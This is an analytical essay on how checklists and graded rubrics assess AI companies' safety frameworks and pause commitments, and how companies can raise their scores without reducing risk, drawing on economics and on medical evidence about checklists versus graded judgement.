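The Future of Life Institute concluded in July 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided earlier pledges to pause. The evidence is not equally strong for all four. OpenAI's April 2025 framework still contained the instruction to halt development at the Critical threshold, so the complaint about OpenAI rests on the competitor clause. (OpenAI has been rewriting the whole document since August, as Constantin reported, and the instruction may change.)

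Reviewers assessed Google DeepMind's halting commitments differently. METR ticked both halting elements in version 3.0 of the framework, while SaferAI gave the company's halting policy no more than 25%. One of the institute's reviewers wrote that the company had effectively voided the pause commitments in earlier versions. These assessments are compatible if the framework still mentions halting but commits the company to very little, which a reader who saw only METR's ticks would miss.

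Meta's text was firmer in the version METR quotes. If a model reaches the critical threshold and Meta cannot mitigate the risk, "we will stop development". SaferAI gave this commitment 50%, with a reservation about the words "uniquely enable". The institute's reviewer found that Meta had since backslid. If that refers to a later revision, METR's tick and SaferAI's 50% both apply to a promise Meta has already changed.

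Anthropic made the clearest break and published its reasons. It mainly argues that a company pausing alone would fall behind less careful rivals and lose its ability to do safety research. It acknowledges that this has not happened yet, but considers it likely enough to prepare for. In an accompanying explanation, it adds that its thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous, that the political climate was hostile to regulation, and that one company might be unable to meet the strictest requirements alone. It cites the think tank RAND's judgement that security against the most capable states is "currently not possible".

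The new policy does still contain commitments to delay, in an appendix. They apply to "highly capable" models, which at the time meant roughly those that could compress two years of AI progress into one. Anthropic promises to delay development and deployment in two situations:

- It has a clear lead. It will then wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
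- All competitors with such models can make strong safety arguments. It will then wait until its own protections are at least as good as theirs.

That does not cover the case where several companies have highly capable models and at least one is careless. Anthropic does not promise to pause in that case, and it cites that case as its reason for changing the policy.

Williams and Freund were critical at first but became more positive. They still think that dropping the commitment to pause makes Anthropic more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks, and they regret losing the signal that a pause would have sent to governments and the public. But they doubt that Anthropic would ever have paused. The old policy also gave the company a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because that would have triggered very costly safeguards. They conclude that an honest statement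 of what Anthropic will do is better than a promise it would not keep, provided that its new risk reports prove informative and other companies do not use the change as an excuse.

The three assessments would record this one revision very differently.

METR's halting elements require a commitment to stop. A strict assessor would say that Anthropic now commits to stopping only in special circumstances, and would remove both ticks. Anthropic would go from nine elements to seven, below Amazon and level with Magic. A lenient assessor would accept the appendix and leave Anthropic at nine.

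Even a zero on halting would lower Anthropic's SaferAI total only from 34% to just under 33%, slightly below OpenAI's, and Anthropic might regain the lost points elsewhere for its new risk reports. The Future of Life Institute's panel, which saw the new policy, raised Anthropic's grade for safety frameworks from C+ to B-.

Neither graded result is necessarily a mistake, since a total or an overall grade is supposed to balance losses against gains. But a reader couldn't tell from either one that the industry's best-known pause commitment had gone. The strict checklist, though the crudest of the three, would show this because it keeps the halting condition separate from the rest of the policy. A graded assessment can do the same if it reports the score for halting on its own.

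In April, version 3.1 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* added that the company may consider pausing in other situations too. By July, version 3.4 said the company would "strongly consider" doing so. This wording is discretionary, so it should not restore a lost tick, although it is a little stronger than the February version.

Version 3.4 also clarified when a model counts as able to automate AI research. Anthropic would not consider the threshold crossed if the overall pace of progress is constant or falling, even if AI tools do so much of the work that progress would be dramatically slower without them. Anthropic reasons that a steady trend may simply continue. The commitments to delay cover only models that cross this threshold, so the definition affects when Anthropic would pause. An assessor checking for capability thresholds would still mark them as present, and one who grades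 detail might give the clearer definition a higher score.

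## How a company can score well without reducing risk

A company that wants a better score can improve its risk controls or its written account of them. Improving the account usually takes less work, and outsiders can see the result. Companies can gradually shift towards the writing without anyone acting in bad faith, because managers notice which kind of work earns praise.

### Ten units of effort

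Economists have a model for this problem. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, study workers who have several tasks when the employer can measure only some of them. One of their examples is a proposal to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. The tests cover basic skills but not curiosity or creative thinking, so critics feared that teachers would take time from the second to spend on the first. (In 1989 a teacher in South Carolina went further and gave her students the answers.)

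In the model, a worker divides time so that the last hour spent on each task brings the same return. A higher reward for one task therefore draws time away from the others. If the employer can't measure a task, the only way to protect the time spent on it is to pay less for the tasks that compete with it, and sometimes the best contract is a fixed wage with no bonus.

The same reasoning applies to safety frameworks. Suppose a company has ten months of staff time to divide between writing its framework and safety practice, meaning the actual tests and safeguards. Two months of writing is enough to mention every element on a checklist. The company also values practice apart from its score, because accidents are expensive and its staff care about safety. The first month of practice is worth 16 to the company, the second 14, and so on down to 2 for the eighth.

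Under a checklist, more than two units of text would earn nothing, so the other eight go to practice.

Now suppose that graders read the framework and reward better text, and that each additional unit of text is worth 7 to the company in reputation. The first five units of practice are each worth between 8 and 16, so the company keeps them. The sixth is worth only 6, so the company moves the last three units to text.

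If the graders can also see some of the practice and give it credit worth 4 per unit, the sixth and seventh units become worth 10 and 8, so the company moves them back to practice. The eighth is worth only 6 even with the credit, so it stays with text.

| Assessment | Units on text | Units on practice |
|---|---|---|
| Checklist | 2 | 8 |
| Rubric, graders see only the text | 5 | 5 |
| Rubric, graders also see some practice | 3 | 7 |

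In this example, the cruder method leaves the most effort for practice. But the numbers are invented, and the result depends on the company keeping the eight spare units in safety work. A company that cares little about practice would put them into its next product. Rewarding text would not reduce that company's safety work, because it would not have used the time for safety anyway.

The result also depends on text and practice competing for the same effort. Holmstrom and Milgrom work out the best reward for a measurable task when a second task can't be measured. The reward should be positive only if this quantity is positive:

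B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂ / C₂₂)

B₁ and B₂ are the employer's gains from one more unit of the measured task and of the unmeasured task, respectively. C₁₂ is how much an extra unit of the measured task raises the marginal cost of the unmeasured one, and C₂₂ is how much an extra unit of the unmeasured task raises that same marginal cost. The ratio C₁₂/C₂₂ is the amount of unmeasured work lost for each extra unit of measured work. In the ten-unit example, each extra unit of text displaces one unit of practice, so rewarding text makes sense only if the public gains more from the text than from the practice it replaces.

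But C₁₂ can also be negative, which means that doing one task makes the other easier. A company that writes down who may halt a release has to decide who that is, which makes a halt easier to carry out. Rewarding this kind of text also improves practice, so an assessor should be more willing to reward a framework for naming a decision-maker than for a well-written statement of principles.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also explain why homeowners rarely offer builders a bonus for finishing on time, while commercial clients often do. Commercial clients can specify and monitor the quality of the work, so the builder can't easily finish sooner by doing a worse job. By the same logic, graded rubrics are safest where graders can see what companies actually do.

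AI companies do not publish how they divide their effort, so there is little direct evidence about it. In its July 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute concluded that leaders at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI sound more reassuring in public than their companies' commercial conduct and positions on legislation justify. It called stated commitments an unreliable proxy for practice. These findings fit the model, but they do not show that writing displaced any safety work.

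### Three clauses on halting deployment

Three invented clauses show what the scores can miss.

- Clause A: "If a model shows concerning capabilities, we may pause its deployment where appropriate."
- Clause B: "We will not deploy a model that meets our High threshold for biological risk until it passes the safeguard tests in Annex 2. If a deployed model meets the threshold, we will withdraw it within 72 hours. The chief executive may waive these requirements if comparable models are already on the market."
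- Clause C: "We will not deploy a model that meets our High threshold for biological risk, and we will withdraw any deployed model that meets it within 72 hours. Only the head of safety may lift the halt, and only after an outside laboratory has reported publicly that the safeguards pass the tests in Annex 2."

The SaferAI scores below are estimates, based on how Stelling and colleagues scored similar wording.

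| Clause | Presence check | Likely SaferAI score for halting |
|---|---|---|
| A | Present if a mention is enough, absent if the rule requires a commitment | 10–25% |
| B | Present | About 50% |
| C | Present | About 75% |

Clause A resembles the weakest real policies on halting, those of Google DeepMind and Naver, which scored 10%. It might score higher than the estimate, since xAI got 50% for a clause that also depends on the word "may". Clause B makes firm commitments and covers withdrawal, but it should lose marks for the waiver, much as Meta was kept to 50% by its condition that a model must "uniquely enable" an attack. Clause C names a trigger, a decision-maker and the evidence needed to lift the halt. It would probably not get full marks, because SaferAI also wants a company to describe how it would pause development before the risk became unacceptable.

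None of these scores depends on where the company sets the High threshold. Suppose the company defines it as the ability to design and produce a new pandemic pathogen without any human help. Clause C would then stay inactive even after models became good enough to help a terrorist who has some laboratory training. If the company instead set the threshold at meaningful help to a novice, the halt would begin much earlier, but the score for halting would be the same. SaferAI grades thresholds under other criteria, mainly for how clearly a company defines them.

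The scores also do not measure whether the company's tests would detect the ability, or whether the head of safety could withstand pressure from a chief executive who can replace them. If competitors usually match a new model within a few months, the chief executive can use clause B's waiver most of the time, and the clause restricts the company little more than clause A does.

The company that wrote clause A might even be the safest of the three. It might have held back two models last year while the company that wrote clause C had never held back any. To find out, an assessor would have to ask when each company last delayed a release, who made the decision and what the tests had shown.

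### Passing a checklist cheaply

The easiest way to pass a checklist is to name an element without giving it content. Such a sentence usually contains no number, date or job title, and a competitor could copy it into its own framework without changing a word. A longer sentence can have the same problem if a qualifier removes most of its content. In February 2025, Meta's framework limited access to its most dangerous models to a few experts and promised protection against theft as far as was "technically feasible and commercially practicable". The words "commercially practicable" let Meta leave out any protection it considers too expensive. Graders can miss such qualifiers. Stelling and colleagues quote the part about access to explain why Meta got 75% for its description of the security its models need.

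A company can also promise to define the element later. The signs are verbs such as "develop" and "explore" with no deadline. In the policy that SaferAI scored, Anthropic wrote that it would develop plans to audit its security programme, and it had not yet defined the security standard for its next level of models, ASL-4. G42 described safeguards for only three of its four levels. Postponement can be honest, since nobody knows exactly which safeguards a much more capable model will need. An honest postponement usually includes a deadline, such as finishing the standard before training a model that might need it. An assessor can also compare successive versions of the framework. If the same promise appears in a third version with no progress, the company is probably putting little effort into it.

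A threshold that is too high is harder to detect, because the text can be precise, firm and complete. One sign is a threshold that applies only when a model can do the whole job. Stelling and colleagues criticise Meta for this. Meta's process for adding newly discovered risks to its framework is one of the best, but it starts only when a model can enable a threat scenario from beginning to end. A model that makes the hardest step easy might never trigger it. Another sign is a large gap between one company's threshold and its competitors' thresholds for the same risk. If none of a company's models has reached a threshold, that alone is little evidence that the threshold is too high, because the models may be weak.

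The last method is to sign a pledge for the credit. Assessors often record signatures because they are public and easy to check. In the Future of Life Institute's index, the indicators for information sharing include the Seoul commitments, the EU's code of practice, an October 2025 statement on superintelligence, and whether the company answered the institute's survey. Some pledges require real work, and signing can be the first step. A pledge deserves less credit if the company can never breach it. The institute reports that in mid-2026 both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, but only if well-resourced companies in several countries, including China, stopped at the same time. Neither company had defined what would trigger such a pause, what would end it or who would judge.

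### Raising a grade

Graded rubrics make some of these methods less profitable, but they reward others.

Companies can write their frameworks to match the published criteria. SaferAI's suggestions for raising each score are meant to lead to better frameworks, but a company could follow them by describing a process that hardly exists instead of creating one. xAI's scores for risk culture show that description alone can earn a company points. It got 50% for the tone set by its leadership, partly for writing that it "seriously considers safety and security", 50% for saying that it might survey its employees about future developments in AI, and 75% for promising to protect whistleblowers. Its average for culture was 58%, second only to Anthropic's 63%, but in 2026 the Future of Life Institute found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI. The institute looked at later evidence and a different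 question, and none of this shows that xAI wrote its framework with the criteria in mind.

Another sign is a passage that fits one criterion well but has no connection to the rest of the framework. Nvidia defines risk as likelihood times severity times observability, and it scored 50% on the criterion for how a company decides which risks to address first. Stelling and colleagues note that the formula does not seem connected to any scenario in which harm occurs. Cohere scored highest on the same criterion, at 75%, but lowest overall.

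A company can also raise its score by adding length, because SaferAI rewards detail. Detail is often useful. For example, Amazon's framework has three pages on security, and an auditor can check whether the company uses the encryption standards named there. But those pages partly describe the key management service that Amazon already sells to its cloud customers, so they were probably easier to write than a plan for testing models. Amazon got 90% for how precisely it defines its security measures and 0% for how often it repeats its evaluations. An assessor can treat a long passage as padding if deleting it from the framework would not free anyone at the company to act differently. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* offers some protection against padding, because its definition of clarity includes being as short as possible.

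A company can also raise its feasibility grade under that rubric by promising only what is easy, though it should then lose marks on credibility.

A company that makes firm promises and breaks them is especially likely to score well when graders look only at the text of its framework. *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports* (Nolan, 2025) describes the best-known case. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card (also called a system card), although it had promised at the Seoul summit to be transparent about its risk assessments. Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI on safety, said the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities, but he gave no results. So xAI may have done the work and failed only to report it, but outsiders had no way of knowing.

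The case against xAI is a little less clear than critics suggest, because its framework was still a draft when it released the model. The stronger complaint therefore concerns the Seoul pledge. xAI also wrote a card later: its *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) mentions "the Grok 4 model card" and reuses that card's test of whether the model refuses harmful requests. But a card helps outsiders most if they have it when people start using the model. Nolan adds that OpenAI and Google had also released models before their reports. An assessor should therefore compare the release and report dates for every company. SaferAI's score for public reporting does not include these dates. xAI received 75%, the joint highest of the twelve, because its framework commits it to disclosure.

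A company can also choose a lenient auditor. The GovAI rubric allows companies to commission their own auditors, although it warns in its conclusion that companies should not "grade their own homework". Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a company could score well for promising an outside audit and then hire someone with too little expertise or independence. Leniency is hard to prove, but an assessor can ask who chose and paid the auditor, whether the auditor may publish its full report, and whether it has ever reported a serious problem. An audit with a narrow scope can have a similar effect. Anthropic got 75% for a roughly annual outside review that covers only "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes".

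### G42 and the people who set the standard

A company can also get help from the people who write the criteria. G42 received help from SaferAI before coming third in SaferAI's study. Stelling and colleagues disclose the connection both where they list the companies and beside the results.

G42 scored 90% for its security standards, its risk committee, its yearly external audits, its channels for staff to report problems, and its plans to share information with governments and other companies. No other company has as many scores of 90% or above. There are innocent explanations for this. SaferAI believes its criteria describe good risk management, so a framework written with its help should meet more of them, and G42 may well have a better framework because of that help. The scores also do not look like favouritism, because G42 got 0% for naming the people responsible for each risk, for board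 oversight and for its plans to control a misaligned model.

Still, the ranking is hard to interpret. A high score normally suggests that a company reached similar conclusions to an outside expert about good practice. Here the expert helped write the framework being scored, so the agreement is weaker evidence. People also tend to read their own writing generously and know what they meant by a vague sentence. Readers can check the scores against the published quotations, but a second set of scores from someone with no connection to G42 would be more convincing. Leaving out G42 would hardly affect the study's main conclusion, since the imaginary framework that combines every company's best provisions would score about 52% instead of 54%.

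Larger developers can influence standards in other ways. METR built its list from what companies had already published, so the early publishers partly determined what later ones would have to include. Anthropic has proposed federal legislation that would require developers to publish a safety framework and system cards and to protect whistleblowers. It was already publishing both documents and had promised to protect staff who report breaches of its policy. A standard modelled on what one company already does will give that company a good score without requiring it to change much. Turning good practice into law is still a reasonable aim, and Anthropic would have to follow the law too.

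### One policy for the law, another for ambition

In December 2025, shortly before California's SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework. It covers cyberattacks, sabotage by AI systems, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It also describes how Anthropic protects model weights and responds to incidents. Anthropic said the framework would meet its duties under SB 53 and other regulations, while its Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary and could go beyond the law. OpenAI made a similar division in May 2026, when it published a Frontier Governance Framework alongside its Preparedness Framework.

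The division could weaken the law. According to eWeek's *Anthropic Backs SB 53*, Senator Scott Wiener, who led the bill, said the law would make companies' voluntary safety commitments legally enforceable. If a company puts its modest commitments in the legal document and its ambitious ones elsewhere, California may be able to enforce only the modest ones. Anthropic argued that SB 53 would stop companies from quietly abandoning their commitments as models became more capable. Two months after publishing the compliance framework, it dropped the pause commitment from its voluntary policy. Anthropic did this openly and gave its reasons, but the law did not prevent it from dropping the commitment.

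Companies also have good reason to keep two documents, one for compliance and one voluntary. If every sentence about safety could lead to a fine under SB 53, lawyers would remove the experimental and ambitious ones first, and the public would learn less about what the company hopes to do. A separate policy lets a company try out a commitment before it is sure of keeping it. The compliance document is not always the weaker one, since Anthropic's defines catastrophic harm in numbers and most voluntary policies do not.

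A company with both a compliance framework and a voluntary policy may be box-ticking or dividing its commitments sensibly. The best evidence is which document contains the most burdensome commitments. If the compliance framework contains the thresholds, the conditions for halting and the name of the person who decides, the voluntary policy adds to a serious legal minimum. If those appear only in the voluntary policy, the fines don't cover the company's most important promises. A cross-reference can complicate the comparison, because it may make parts of the voluntary policy part of the compliance framework.

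Assessors can easily reward a company for dividing its commitments between two documents without noticing that they are doing so. Stelling and colleagues scored Anthropic's voluntary policy rather than its compliance framework because they considered the policy more comprehensive. That was sensible for a study of what companies are willing to promise, but the policy is the wrong document for finding out what a regulator could enforce. The Future of Life Institute gave a single grade covering both of Anthropic's documents, so readers can't tell which commitments earned it.

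The institute also reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published or updated fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached in the United States and the EU. It says these frameworks have "weak teeth" because some lack numerical thresholds, independent audits or clear decision-making authority. Legal deadlines seem to get companies to write more, but it is less clear that they have led to additional commitments.

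### What a hollow promise is still good for

Defenders of weak commitments can reasonably reply that even a commitment made for show gives outsiders something to hold the company to. Signing the pledge in Seoul may have required little of xAI, but the pledge is a large part of why the missing Grok 4 model card was a story. DeepSeek never signed, so nobody could accuse it of breaking that pledge. An employee who asks for more time to test a model is also in a stronger position if the company has publicly promised to test it.

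Written commitments can also have legal consequences outside SB 53. California's lawsuit against OpenAI includes the allegation that the company failed to follow its own internal policies. The court may reject this allegation, but the state could not have made it if OpenAI had not written those policies down.

The reply works only for commitments that a company can break. "We will publish a model card with each release" is short and has little detail, but anyone can check whether the company kept it. No one could show that a company had broken Clause A, because it can always answer that a pause was not appropriate. A checklist that accepts both kinds of wording gives companies little reason to choose the kind that can be checked. Empty commitments can also do harm if a legislator or customer takes the checklist's ticks as evidence that the problem is under control and stops asking questions.

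### Candour that costs marks

Penalising weak wording can penalise companies for admitting uncertainty. AI developers often do not know whether their tests are good enough or which safeguards a future model will need. A company that admits this will write "may" and "we expect" more often than one that pretends to know. SaferAI scores discretionary language lower, so the company that pretends to know could get the better score.

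Google DeepMind may have lost marks for being candid about uncertainty. It calls its thresholds for misaligned models "exploratory and intended for illustration only" and therefore does not say how much of that risk it would accept. Stelling and colleagues gave it 10% on how well it describes its risk tolerance. They also objected that it leaves "severe harm" undefined for other risks, so its candour explains at most part of the low score. Cohere excludes risks from autonomous AI partly because research on them is immature. It got 10% on how well it justifies its exclusions. The research is immature, but that is a poor reason to ignore a possible catastrophe.

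Stelling and colleagues write that flexible wording may suit a framework meant to help a company learn, and they mention the argument that rigid commitments can distort how a company assesses risk. Williams and Freund raised this problem about Anthropic's old pause commitment. Outsiders who want to hold a company to account still need wording that it can violate, so the same sentence may deserve different grades for different purposes.

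Graders can avoid some of the problem by rewarding candour. Under one of SaferAI's criteria, companies earn credit for stating the assumptions behind their measures against loss of control, so a company that claimed certainty would score lower. Google DeepMind got 50%, the highest score of the twelve companies, for recognising that such measures depend on assumptions about how a model tends to behave.

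Readers can also check what a company will do while it remains uncertain. One company might write, "We may adjust our safeguards as our understanding improves." Another might write, "We do not know whether our tests would reveal this ability, so until we do, we will apply the High safeguards to every model larger than our current one." The second company admits more ignorance and commits to more. SaferAI would probably also score the second statement higher, because its interim rule is firm.

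## What medicine found when it compared checklists with graded judgement

Nobody has tested whether a checklist or a graded rubric assesses a safety framework more accurately. Medical researchers have tested similar choices for decades, because they need to know which doctors are competent, which clinical trials to believe and whether checklists make surgery safer. They can also check their instruments against separate measures, such as a doctor's years of training or the number of patients who die.

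### Marking doctors at work

Medical schools often test clinical skill with an objective structured clinical examination (OSCE). Candidates move between stations and perform a task at each one, such as interviewing an actor who plays a patient, while an examiner scores them. The examiner may use a checklist to record whether the candidate did each listed thing, or a global rating scale to grade how well the candidate did, either overall or on a few broad aspects. The global rating scale is more like a graded rubric.

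*OSCE checklists do not capture increasing levels of expertise* (Hodges, Regehr and colleagues, 1999) is a study of two psychiatry stations whose title states its main finding. It became the main basis for medical educators' belief that rating scales, unlike checklists, pick up growing expertise. One explanation is that checklists reward thoroughness. A student may ask every question on the list, while an experienced doctor may skip half of them because the first few answers have already ruled out some diagnoses. In a follow-up, *The challenge of creating new OSCE measures*, Hodges, McNaughton and colleagues (2002) filmed 14 students, 14 trainee family doctors and 14 qualified family doctors in two interviews each to find out how experts' interviewing differs.

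Two stations are weak evidence for a general rule. In 2019 Wood and Pugh tested the rule on hospital doctors in their first four years of specialist training, using three rounds of a nine-station examination. Rating-scale scores rose with training while checklist scores did not at only one of the 27 stations. At 13 stations both rose equally. Wood and Pugh conclude that examiners should choose the instrument that suits the purpose of the examination rather than assume that one detects expertise better. However, their candidates were all trainees, and the argument about skipped questions applies best to doctors with many years of practice.

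The broadest comparison comes from Ilgen, Ma and colleagues (2015), in *A systematic review of validity evidence for checklists versus global rating scales*. They found 45 studies, with 1,819 trainees in all, in which examiners had used both instruments on the same simulated task. Most of the tasks were surgery, endoscopy, resuscitation or anaesthesia. The checklists had 19 items on average and the rating scales had six. Where studies reported reliability, the review pooled the figures (1 would be perfect consistency):

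| Kind of consistency | Checklists | Global rating scales |
|---|---|---|
| Between examiners scoring the same performance | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Between items on the same form | 0.66 | 0.92 |
| Between stations | 0.69 | 0.80 |

The first row is the surprise. People usually defend checklists as more objective, yet two examiners agreed almost as well when they graded as when they ticked. The difference of 0.03 is well within the margin of error. (Both figures are probably flattering. Many studies deliberately mixed beginners with experts, and it is easy to agree on who is better when the candidates are far apart.)

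The other two rows favour rating scales, but they are harder to interpret. The checklist figure for consistency between items rests on four studies, and its confidence interval runs from 0 to 0.84. High consistency between items can also result from an examiner liking a candidate and marking everything up. Rating scales may be more consistent between stations partly because nearly all the studies with several stations used the same scale at every station, whereas each station had its own checklist.

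Checklist and rating scale scores had a pooled correlation of 0.76, so each explains about 58% of the variation in the other. The correlation may be inflated because the same person filled in both forms in 39 of the 45 studies. The two instruments usually distinguished levels of training about equally well, but when one did better, it was typically the rating scale.

One compromise is to have examiners fill in the checklist first and then grade, which Regehr and colleagues tried on surgical skills in 1998. Experts' global ratings predicted a candidate's level of training, and independent judgements of the finished operation, better than checklists did. Having the checklist as well did not make the experts' ratings more reliable or valid. This result is specific to experts, and a list of what to look for might help novice examiners more.

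### Twenty-five ways to score a clinical trial

Before doctors rely on a set of clinical trials, someone has to judge how trustworthy each trial is. By 1995 there were 25 scales and nine checklists for this purpose, with between 3 and 57 items each. A scale produces a total score, and a reviewer might trust only the trials that score above some cut-off.

In 1999 Jüni and colleagues tested what happens when a reviewer picks a different scale. They used 25 scales to score each of 17 trials comparing two forms of heparin, a drug that prevents blood clots after surgery. For each scale, they divided the trials into high and low quality and worked out how well the newer form did in each group.

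- On six scales, the newer drug was not significantly better in the high-quality trials, but it was in the low-quality ones.
- On seven scales, the result was the opposite, and only the high-quality trials showed a benefit.
- On the other twelve, the two groups gave similar answers.

Across different scales applied to the same 17 trials, the estimated reduction in clots in the high-quality trials ranged from 10% to 37%. A careful reviewer who trusted only good trials could therefore have recommended the newer drug or found no case for it, depending on the choice of scale, which few readers would have noticed.

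Jüni and colleagues also found no significant association between the trials' total scores and their results. They then looked at three features of the trials separately and found that one mattered. When the people assessing the outcome knew which drug a patient had received, the trial exaggerated the newer drug's benefit by 35% on average. The confidence interval runs from 1% to 57%, so the size of this effect is very uncertain, but the total scores did not show it at all.

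*Evaluating the role of quality assessment of primary studies in systematic reviews* (2005) applied several established scales to trials of cancer treatment and found that they disagreed, as scales had for heparin. In a review of head and neck cancer, 2 comparisons came from "high quality" trials according to a three-item scale, and 14 did according to a six-item version of the same scale. The scales were evidently not interchangeable, even though all of them had passed tests of reliability and validity.

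### Why Cochrane stopped adding up the points

Cochrane is an international network that reviews medical evidence. Its handbook "emphatically" discourages reviewers from appraising trials with scales that produce a summary score. In the 2017 edition, Higgins, Altman and Sterne give several reasons in *Assessing risk of bias in included studies*. A total score requires weights, which are hard to justify. The evidence does not support using totals to measure whether a trial's result is right. Readers also find it hard to see what went into a total.

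Weighting items can let good reporting offset bias in a trial's score. Suppose the doctors in a trial knew which patients had received the drug when they assessed them, but the trial's report explains carefully how the researchers chose the sample size. On many scales, that explanation earns back some of the points lost because the doctors knew, even though it does nothing to correct the bias.

Cochrane has reviewers judge each source of bias in a trial separately (Higgins, Altman and colleagues, 2011, *The Cochrane Collaboration's tool for assessing risk of bias in randomised trials*). For each item, the reviewer first records what the trial did, with quotations where possible, and then judges the risk of bias as low, high or unclear. Two people do this independently and discuss their differences. "Unclear" covers trials that do not report enough detail, so a reviewer need not treat missing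 information as proof that the trial was flawed or sound.

The judgement can also depend on what the trial measured. Doctors who know who received the drug may well be biased in judging whether a cancer has returned, but their knowledge will hardly affect a count of deaths taken from a public register, so no fixed number of points for blinding could be right for both measures.

In one comparison, the method took reviewers 8.8 minutes per trial, against 1.5 minutes for an older scale. Agreement between reviewers was also low. On a measure where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect, they reached only 0.32 on missing outcome data and 0.13 on selective reporting of results. Higgins and colleagues expected some of this. They point out that it is easier to check whether more than 20% of patients dropped out than to judge whether a drop-out rate of 21% distorted the result, but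 a trial that lost 19% may still be biased. They would rather have an uncertain answer to the right question. A figure of 0.13 is still hard to defend, because at that level the judgement depends mostly on who makes it. Cochrane has since revised the tool, but critics find the new version complex and hard to apply consistently.

Cochrane reviewers still reach overall verdicts. For each important outcome, they consider five domains, including risk of bias, and rate the certainty of the whole body of evidence as high, moderate, low or very low. Cochrane rejects adding up points to reach a verdict, because a total lets a strength in one area offset a fatal weakness in another.

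### A full report of a bad trial

Medical journals also use a checklist called CONSORT, which lists what researchers should report about a randomised trial. A report can include everything on the list even if the trial was poor. For example, researchers might report that doctors knew in advance which treatment the next patient would get, which would have let them steer healthier patients towards the new drug. Researchers also sometimes run a careful trial but describe it badly.

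Higgins and colleagues note that many quality scales confused how well a trial was reported with how well it was conducted. Reviewers often gave a trial points for reporting how patients were allocated, even if the method was poor. One widely used scale for trials of pain treatment focused mostly on reporting and did not assess whether doctors could foresee the next patient's treatment, one of the most important sources of bias.

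Like CONSORT, a presence check on a safety framework is useful because nobody can judge quality when the information is missing.

Reviewers can ask researchers about details missing from an article, but the answers tend to be too positive. In a survey of 104 trialists, 43% said that their data analysts had not known which patients received which treatment, but only 3% of the published articles mentioned this. Some trialists may have taken this precaution without reporting it, but Higgins and colleagues think the 43% figure is unlikely to be true. They advise reviewers to ask an open question first, such as how the researchers decided which treatment the next patient would get, because people can tell from a yes-or-no question which answer would look good.

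### Surgical checklists in eight hospitals and in Ontario

In surgery, the people doing the work use the checklist themselves. The World Health Organization's version has 19 items, which the team confirms aloud before the anaesthetic, before the first incision and before the patient leaves the room. The team checks, for example, that it has the right patient, that the patient has received antibiotics within the past hour, and that everyone has introduced themselves by name and role.

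Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009), in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*, tested the checklist in eight hospitals, including hospitals in Seattle and London and a rural district hospital in Tanzania. They followed 3,733 patients before the hospitals introduced it and 3,955 afterwards. The share of patients who died in hospital within 30 days of surgery fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and the share with a major complication fell from 11.0% to 7.0%.

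These effects are large for a one-page checklist, and their cause is unclear. The researchers tracked six of the safety steps. The share of patients who received all six rose from 34% before the checklist to 57% afterwards. At one hospital, better use of antibiotics seems to explain the improvement. Correct use rose from 30% to 96%, and wound infections fell from 20.5% to 3.6%. At another, 94% of patients received all six steps both before and after the checklist was introduced, yet complications fell from 11.6% to 7.0%. Something else must have changed there. It may have been the introductions and briefings, which nobody measured, or something unrelated to the checklist.

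Haynes and colleagues discuss the Hawthorne effect, in which people do better because they know someone is observing them. They found the same improvement whether or not a researcher was in the room, but the staff still knew their hospital was in a study. The study also had no control group, because surgeons and nurses move between operating rooms and would have taken the checklist with them. The researchers kept the study to less than a year to limit the effect of slow background trends.

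Urbach and colleagues reported in 2014 that deaths did not fall significantly after hospitals across Ontario adopted surgical checklists, even though the hospitals reported high compliance.

Box-ticking is the most relevant explanation here. A hospital can truthfully report that its staff completed the form without knowing whether they stopped, listened and checked. Even in the eight pilot hospitals, with training and a full-time data collector, staff missed at least one of the six steps for more than four in ten patients. Very high compliance across a whole province therefore raises doubts about what the hospitals were counting.

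Another possible explanation is that the pilot hospitals had much more help, including a local project leader, management support, information about their own weak points and a visit from the lead researchers. Ontario's hospitals may also have had less to gain. In the four pilot hospitals in rich countries, one of which was in Toronto, the death rate fell only from 0.9% to 0.6%, which could easily have been chance. Most of the fall came from hospitals in poorer countries, where the rate went from 2.1% to 1.0%, so the two studies conflict less than their headline results suggest. The first study may also have overestimated the effect. Before-and-after figures cannot separate these explanations, and more than one may be true.

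### What carries over to safety frameworks

Trial appraisal is the closest match, because the reviewer has to judge a text written by an interested party. The objection to totals is about arithmetic, so it applies almost unchanged to SaferAI's weighted percentages. Jüni's result also suggests that anyone who publishes a ranking of frameworks could easily test it by recalculating it with other reasonable weights and reporting which positions change.

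The comparison between trials and frameworks is imperfect. A trial report describes what the researchers did, whereas a framework mostly describes what a company intends to do. Reviewers of trials also have evidence about which flaws matter, because researchers have compared large numbers of trials with and without each flaw. Nobody has done this for frameworks, so an assessor who treats the halting condition as more important than the update procedure is relying on an argument. The argument is good, but nobody has tested it in the way that researchers tested the quality scales, which failed.

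The examination results apply less well to safety frameworks. OSCE examiners watched candidates work, whereas grading a framework is more like reading a candidate's essay about how they would treat a patient. Unlike an exam candidate, a company can also spend months revising its work against the mark scheme. The reliability figures come mostly from technical tasks and very mixed groups of trainees, so an assessor should not expect agreement of 0.78 when grading a few leading developers with similar frameworks.

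Two findings from the examinations are still useful warnings. A checklist is not automatically more objective than a grade, and it may add little to the grade of an expert who has already seen everything relevant. Graders of frameworks have often not seen everything, since an escape clause may be in a footnote, so a list of things to look for may help them more than it helped the surgeons.

The surgical studies are most relevant to work inside a company, where staff might go through a list of tests and approvals before each release. They don't show whether anyone is safer when outsiders tick off elements in a document, which is a different kind of checklist. Ontario's experience is a reason to give little weight to a company's own report that it completed every step. An auditor can adapt Cochrane's open question and ask staff to describe what happened before the last release, without first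 telling them what the framework requires.

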